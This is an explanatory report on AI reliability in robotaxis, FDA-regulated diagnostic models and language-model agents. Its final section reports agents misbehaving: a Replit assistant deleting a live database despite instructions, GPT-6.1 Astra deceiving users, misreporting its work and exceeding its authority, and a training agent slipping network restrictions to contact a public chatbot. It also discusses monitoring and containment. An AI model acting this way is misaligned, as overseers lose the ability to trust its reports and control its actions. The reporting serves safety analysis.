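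Crash rates don't capture any of this, because passing a school bus leads to a crash only if a child is in the way. They also leave out blocked ambulances. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes. If a stationary robotaxi delays a fire engine, someone may die as a result, but the death would not be added to any company's crash count.

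Another investigation concerns what a careful driver would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo was travelling at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica when a child ran out from between cars. The Waymo hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked to below 6 miles an hour before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This comparison assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. A driver who noticed the school and the line of parents' cars might have been going more slowly, in which case the car's quick braking only partly made up for approaching too fast.

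### What the last stretch cost

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and met its early demonstration goals about 18 months later. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, roughly ten years after that. The 15-year estimate in Buteau's compilation of Dolgov's remarks makes sense only if the period ends with the much larger service of the mid-2020s.

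The spending is harder to establish:

| Item | Amount | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's project, 2009 to 2015, according to a court document | $1.1 billion | Basic research and early sensor development |
| Waymo's funding rounds, 2020 to early 2026 | About $27 billion | Vehicles, depots, expansion and money not yet spent |
| Annual operating losses of Alphabet's "Other Bets", 2019 to 2024 | More than $4 billion a year | Other Alphabet companies, such as its delivery drones and health research |
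| General Motors' spending on Cruise, 2016 to 2024 | More than $10 billion | A purpose-built vehicle, city operations and the cost of acquiring the company |

Waymo has raised about 25 times as much since 2020 as Google spent in the first seven years. This doesn't confirm Dolgov's rule that each nine costs ten times as much as the last, because the later money paid for a transport business as well as better software. A fleet of 3,000 cars needs chargers, cleaners and insurance even if its software never improves. No company has published what it spent on lowering its failure rate, or measured the rate at enough points to show what each nine cost. Cruise spent $10 billion without creating a lasting service.

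Remote assistance is closer to a running cost of unreliability, because the car sends a request for help when it can't resolve a situation itself. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Covering those positions around the clock takes about 300 people, while putting a safety driver in every car would take more than 12,000. In 2023, Cruise said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that one assistant could cover 15 to 20 cars.

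These ratios also reflect company policy. Waymo could employ fewer assistants by letting its cars act on less certain judgements, and the savings in wages would look like progress in reliability. It could also program its cars to request help more often, for example at every school bus. That would cost more and make the software look worse, but it might make the service safer. It would not have changed the outcome of the January incident in Austin, because the car did request help.

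## Medical devices: approving models that will be updated

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic models before sale, whereas Waymo can deploy new driving software without a federal review. A manufacturer that significantly changes a diagnostic model normally has to apply again, though FDA now approves some changes in advance. FDA also accepts far higher error rates than an aviation regulator would for a critical function.

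### Why medicine accepts more errors

A model that misses a quarter of breast cancers can be worth using because radiologists miss about as many. Germany's screening programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though it uses double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If regulators required 99.9% reliability, patients would be left with the 70% detection rate. Airliners, by contrast, already fly safely without neural networks, so adding one offers much less potential benefit and more risk.

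A clinician also usually sees the model's output before anyone acts on it. This helps more with false alarms than with missed disease. A radiologist can dismiss a mark on a harmless shadow, but may not look closely at an image the model classified as normal.

Making a model more cautious also does harm, because it produces more false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among their effects.

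### What an extra point of sensitivity costs

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Prevalence is the share of those tested who have the disease.

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 have breast cancer, a prevalence of 0.7%. A test with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 98.5% finds 518 of the cancers, misses 182 and raises about 1,490 false alarms, so about one flagged woman in four has cancer. If the prevalence were a tenth as high, the number of false alarms would hardly change, but only about one flagged woman in 30 would have cancer.

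The clinic can find more cancers by lowering the score at which it calls a woman back. Each extra point of sensitivity finds seven more cancers, but the number of extra false alarms depends on the starting sensitivity. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| Increase in sensitivity | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
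|---|---|---|
| 74% to 75% | 120 | 17 |
| 90% to 91% | 760 | 110 |
| 95% to 96% | 2,250 | 320 |
| 98% to 99% | 8,900 | 1,270 |

At 99% sensitivity, the clinic would call back almost a third of healthy women. A better model or a better image can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, but changing the threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers ran MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, to test whether AI could improve both numbers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a model called Transpara scored each examination first. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the model's findings available to them.

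In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the results for the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers detected between screenings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

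Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points with no loss of specificity. In the worked example, lowering the threshold alone to get the same gain would have added about 1,100 false alarms per 100,000 women. Radiologists also did 44% less reading.

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, and it did. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to establish how many women benefit.

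### Three routes to the American market

FDA puts devices in classes I to III by risk. Many in class I and some in class II need no review before sale, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains. The others mostly take one of three routes:

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, often through laboratory tests and stored patient data |
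| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls that FDA may write for that kind of device |
| Premarket approval | Class III, the highest risk | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials |

None of these routes sets a general limit on errors. FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). A year earlier it had 1,451 (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*).

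Few of these devices have evidence like MASAI's. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the public documents for all 903 devices listed up to August 2024. The documents reported a study of clinical performance for only 505 of them. Of those studies, 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised. Manufacturers may have run studies that the documents omit, but doctors choosing a device can't see those studies.

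Doctors also often can't tell whether a device was tested on patients like theirs. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024, patients' sex was reported for 73 and their race or ethnicity for only 26.

Branson Lee and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that clinical studies would have prevented the recalls, though they might have caught faults that appeared so early. The recall figures also leave out any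 faults that went unnoticed.

### A sepsis model outside FDA review

Some models reach patients without FDA review. Epic, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital.

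Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, with about eight alerts for each case found. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the flagged sepsis patients, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

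Epic had reported that its model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan, the model did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. STAT, a health news site, reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Epic also made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection.

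The model could avoid review because a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The exemption requires, among other things, that the software not analyse medical images and that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA said in 2022 that software warning of sepsis generally counts as a device, and in 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis test through the De Novo route.

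FDA's latest guidance on decision support, from January 2026, keeps the distinction between device and non-device software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The weakness is that doctors who can review a recommendation may not do so, especially if they are busy and have seen seven false alarms.

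### Planning updates in advance

If Epic's model had been an authorised device, retraining it at each hospital could have required repeated applications. A manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in the original application so that FDA can review them together with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows them on all three authorisation routes.

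FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public briefing, goes through the plan's three parts and applies them to an imaging system that highlights possible cancers:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. It also says whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. In the example, the change is to retrain the model to find lesions faster.
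2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks beforehand. The imaging system's sensitivity and specificity must not fall below a set level.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, compared with the unmodified device. It also considers effects on the device's other functions.

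In FDA's example, retraining makes the system 20% faster and its accuracy stays statistically equivalent. The manufacturer records the change and releases it without a new application. It then wants to use the system with a different dose of an imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover this change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

A planned change that misses its pass mark also falls outside the plan. Changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a lung-cancer detector can't turn it into a heart-disease detector, but it could cover retraining for a subgroup of the original patients once more data are available. Plans may include updates that the software makes automatically, though FDA advises manufacturers to set clear limits on them.

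Under the plan, a manufacturer must decide before an update what performance would be unacceptable, whereas a software team running a staged rollout can decide afterwards. FDA also stops small declines from accumulating through the 510(k) route by requiring a competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan to compare its product with the version of that device before any planned changes.

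Plans are optional, and only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyzes chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if those data are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

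| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Even the better version misses more than half the cases in this mixed set of scans. It may still be useful, because patients with unclear scans may otherwise need a surgical biopsy, which kills some of them.

The plan required version 2 to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Version 2 passed because the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. It found three more patients than version 1, a difference that could be due to chance.

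A 10-point margin is generous. With this much uncertainty, a version that was five points less sensitive would have had a better than even chance of passing, and three such updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points. The plan's other requirement is stricter. Tests of each version must show that its sensitivity is above 30% and its specificity above 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, a version meets the sensitivity requirement if it finds at least 33 of the 83 patients, and version 1 found 34.

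The developers kept the 300 patients out of the training data, but a model becomes more likely to pass by luck each time they reuse the test set. Testing on new patients would prevent this, but few hospitals have many patients whose diagnosis is supported by surgical tissue, as it was in 284 of the 300 cases.

### Generative models

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. That year, two products that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists received "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale.

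On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its main ideas. FDA would judge a function's risk by how independently it acts, on a range from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would first run the device on standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, then confirm the results on real cases, for example by running it in a hospital without showing staff its output.

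FDA compares approving learned models to training and licensing doctors, since nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet. The comparison has the same flaw as giving a driverless car a driving test, because a model may answer hard questions correctly and still make a basic mistake, such as reporting a tumour in the wrong lung.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

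Lawyers' most common practical complaint is that developers still can't tell whether FDA regulates their product. Covington (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify which generative functions count as devices. Lenz asks how developers should define acceptable performance when outputs vary, which may be a harder problem. Unlike a cancer detector, which is right or wrong about each patient, a drafted report can describe the tumour correctly but overlook a fracture and invent an old operation. Until developers can set a pass mark for such a report, they can't write a convincing change control plan for the model that drafts it.

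FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two measures of risk but wants FDA to refine them. The head of FDA's digital health centre has said that formal guidance is the goal.

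## Language-model agents: reliability over long tasks and release decisions

A radiologist can correct a drafted X-ray report before anyone acts on it, but a language-model agent may take hundreds of actions before a person looks at any of them. One bad action can ruin the task or cause other damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

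### How errors compound

If a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability

P = pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, the agent needs a per-step success rate *p* of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%. Each additional nine in *p* lets the agent attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

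The formula assumes that errors are independent. If an agent instead errs on 10% of steps in a tenth of its tasks and never errs in the others, its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Dependence can also make an agent less reliable, because an early mistake stays in the text the model reads before each later step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's outputs become less reliable as this text grows.

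The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the probability becomes

P = (1 − (1 − c)(1 − p))ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of 100-step tasks if it repairs 90% of its errors, and 99% if it repairs 99% of them. A coding agent can often repair errors by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. But some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. If five of the 100 steps are irreversible, the agent has a 95% chance of success even if it repairs every error in the other 95, so a developer who can add only a few checks should put them before the irreversible steps.

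### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to separate what an agent can do from what it does dependably. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

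and researchers average each over all tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on both:

| | Always completes 90% of tasks, never the rest | Has a 90% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |

A programmer who has good tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the relevant measure. An airline whose agent handles the same refund request from five customers needs it to be right all five times. A high pass@k is of little use to the airline, because achieving that success rate requires somebody to check the attempts and discard the failures.

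Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent runs of a task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n* runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the measured success rate of 80% would give 64%. This method overestimates pass^2 on average, because chance variation in the measured rate inflates its square.

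### Does reliability keep up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, released their study of agent reliability in February 2026 and later revised it for a machine-learning conference, correcting an error in one of their calculations. They took four dimensions from safety-critical engineering and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What they measured | How they measured it |
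|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions | Faults injected with 20% probability, altered tools, and five rewordings of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures | The agent rated its own confidence after finishing |
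| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Another language model judged the record of each run |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 problems that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second came from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

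Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded.

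The agents' confidence became more accurate on average, with Anthropic's models doing particularly well. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks to check. The agents' ability to report higher confidence in their successes than in their failures generally improved on τ-bench. It did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

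"Reliability" here counts consistent failure as well as consistent success. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time scores the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The score falls from 1 to 0 when an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, though most users would consider that progress. New agents fail less often than old ones despite the flat trend, but a customer still can't count on getting the same result twice. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would also score 0.2 on average, although its true score is 0.

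The newest models broke rules much less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with a minor violation counted as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for small billing errors, but few companies would accept one leak of customers' data to avoid four such errors.

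The study covers only two kinds of work and uses one program to run the models on each, so a different program might give different results. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. They note that coding assistants became popular while programmers still reviewed the output.

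### What a higher success rate costs in task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time. The gap between the two horizons shows how much shorter tasks have to be for the model to reach the higher success rate.

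If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its success rate would be e^(−λt), where *t* is the task's length and λ is the constant error rate. Its 80% horizon would then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the forum user tdko recorded a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is thus more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer.

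METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58, and the curve can then be extended to higher success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
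| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

At 99.9%, the curve gives a task length of about a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to read an instruction, so the curve is clearly unreliable at that level. The 99% figure is doubtful too. But the direction is believable, because Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some short ones need a skill the model lacks. More attempts at those tasks would not help much.

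The gap can also be expressed in time. If horizons doubled every four months and the curve kept its shape, the 80% horizon would reach 4 hours 49 minutes in about 14 months, and the 99% horizon would reach it in nearly four years. Each further nine would add roughly two years. That would fit Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work only if developers' effort per year stayed constant.

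In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main authors warns against reading too much into these numbers. A horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a given success rate, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually works much faster than the person would. The estimates are also imprecise. The upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours. According to The Decoder, METR attributed this to noise from having too few tasks.

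In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The newest models soon reached the set's limits again, and in May *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of high reliability. By the failure-free bound, a model that completed all 31 of the longest tasks would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less than about 9% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tasks without a failure, each equivalent to at least a day of skilled work.

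### A million steps without an error

Some long tasks can be made reliable much more cheaply. Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Earlier research had found that leading models could write out a full solution for five or six discs, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely as more discs were added. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

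The MAKER system prompts a model for only one move at a time. Each request contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects several replies and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because a long reply about a simple move probably means the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

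If each reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is wrong, which is about the rate Meyerson and colleagues saw for short replies:

| Lead required | Errors per move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
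| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER required a lead of three votes and solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model.

Each vote added to the required lead gains three nines per move in this example. The expected number of replies for *s* moves is approximately

s × k / (2p − 1),

plus replacements for the discarded replies. The *k* needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of *s*, so the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*. A task of a billion moves would need a lead of four votes instead of three, which raises the cost per move by only a third.

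This depends on dividing the work into very small pieces. If each request covered 10,000 moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if all 10,000 moves matched. Few replies would be entirely right, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would be about 15,000 times as high.

Voting also works only if errors differ from one reply to the next. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same one wrong twice. That rules out a strong tendency to repeat mistakes, but a sample of that size could easily miss a few bad positions in a million. The full run did contain some. Before MAKER discarded the suspicious replies, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds. If a model chooses a particular wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead yields the right move only 23% of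 the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead yields it less than 2% of the time. The votes could come from different models, but those also tend to share errors.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, the researchers supplied the strategy, and they could measure the error rate beforehand because they already knew the solution. No move takes effect until the vote is over. Copying records between two databases might have similar properties. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund does not, because two good replies may use different words and five replies can share the same misreading of the policy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one. They leave most of the work on devising plans to future research, though they report promising early trials on multiplying large numbers.

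### The case for releasing agents with flaws

Many of the jobs agents do can't be divided into a million checkable moves, so developers must decide how much unexplained failure to accept. AI companies have mostly followed the software industry's habit of releasing a model, watching how it behaves and improving it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends a cautious version of this, which the company calls iterative deployment, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do over hours or days of work. In the company's view, a developer should therefore test the model, give it to a limited group, monitor it closely, and be ready to pause or return to an earlier version.

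OpenAI had done this with a model for long tasks. Employees' use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, so it withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. The argument is strong, at least for finding faults, because METR's 31 long tasks could hardly reveal a fault that appears once in 10,000 jobs, whereas a few thousand employees might find it within days.

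How much harm a rare fault does after release depends on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose a fault seriously harms one person per million tasks, customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, and the developer needs a day to respond after the first report. About ten more people would be harmed in that day, or 0.1 on average if only 1% of customers had the new version. But if the agent concealed nine out of ten of these failures, an average of ten people would be harmed by the time the developer heard of one, however few customers had the new version.

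### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) explains that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

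These two faults undermine the conditions that make early release tolerable. A developer can't learn from failures that the agent hides, and a rollback can't reverse a purchase or a deletion that nobody approved. The decision was therefore consistent with both iterative deployment and a stricter rule. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

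The faults were also connected with the new model's greater persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this benefit against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work. In the published remarks, Jain did not say what failure rate would have met it.

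Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the older model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Comparing each model with the last one prevents a decline but doesn't show that either is safe enough. Medical regulators face the same problem with updates, and partly address it by also requiring a fixed minimum standard.

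### Safety cases before training

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also called for a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before they continue it. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training in which a model often uses real software tools, so it can do harm long before release. Eight days before OpenAI made this proposal, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline had found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

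The documents should ideally be safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines, as thezvi summarises them, cover the model's behaviour, the training tasks and how the company grades them, containment, monitoring, and investigations after incidents. They also call for written dissents, a way to pause or reverse the training, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

The case for this rule is that it makes developers consider what could go wrong while they can still prevent it. Someone who must argue that an agent cannot reach the internet will look for gaps in the network before the agent finds them. Passengers in a test car can at least brake, but an agent that escapes onto other companies' computers may be hard to stop.

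OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each generation of models brings new abilities. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case is also tied to a given context. SMIRK's developers could limit their case to a rural road in daylight, but a general-purpose agent has no such domain, and during training its developers don't yet know what it will be able to do. The three people who approve the training run also work for the company that wants to train the model. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and wants attempted violations to count as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. He considers the full list far better than current practice but insufficient for a highly advanced system.

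In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research, and says that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A second independent channel would add much more, about 100%, but the value of the monitoring depends on how many violations it catches and what happens after it catches them.

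The September incident tested both. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, within OpenAI's target of 30. Staff, who were the fallback, stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, although the August rules expected them to pause a run for a likely serious violation if they couldn't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

### What has changed since September

When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. By then it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. They still allow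 iterative deployment, since employees use each model before customers do, so the requirements and iterative deployment now apply to different stages of the same process.

A company that waits while its competitors don't may lose customers without making the public much safer. OpenAI has proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because both early release and a safety case depend on noticing failures, but the proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.
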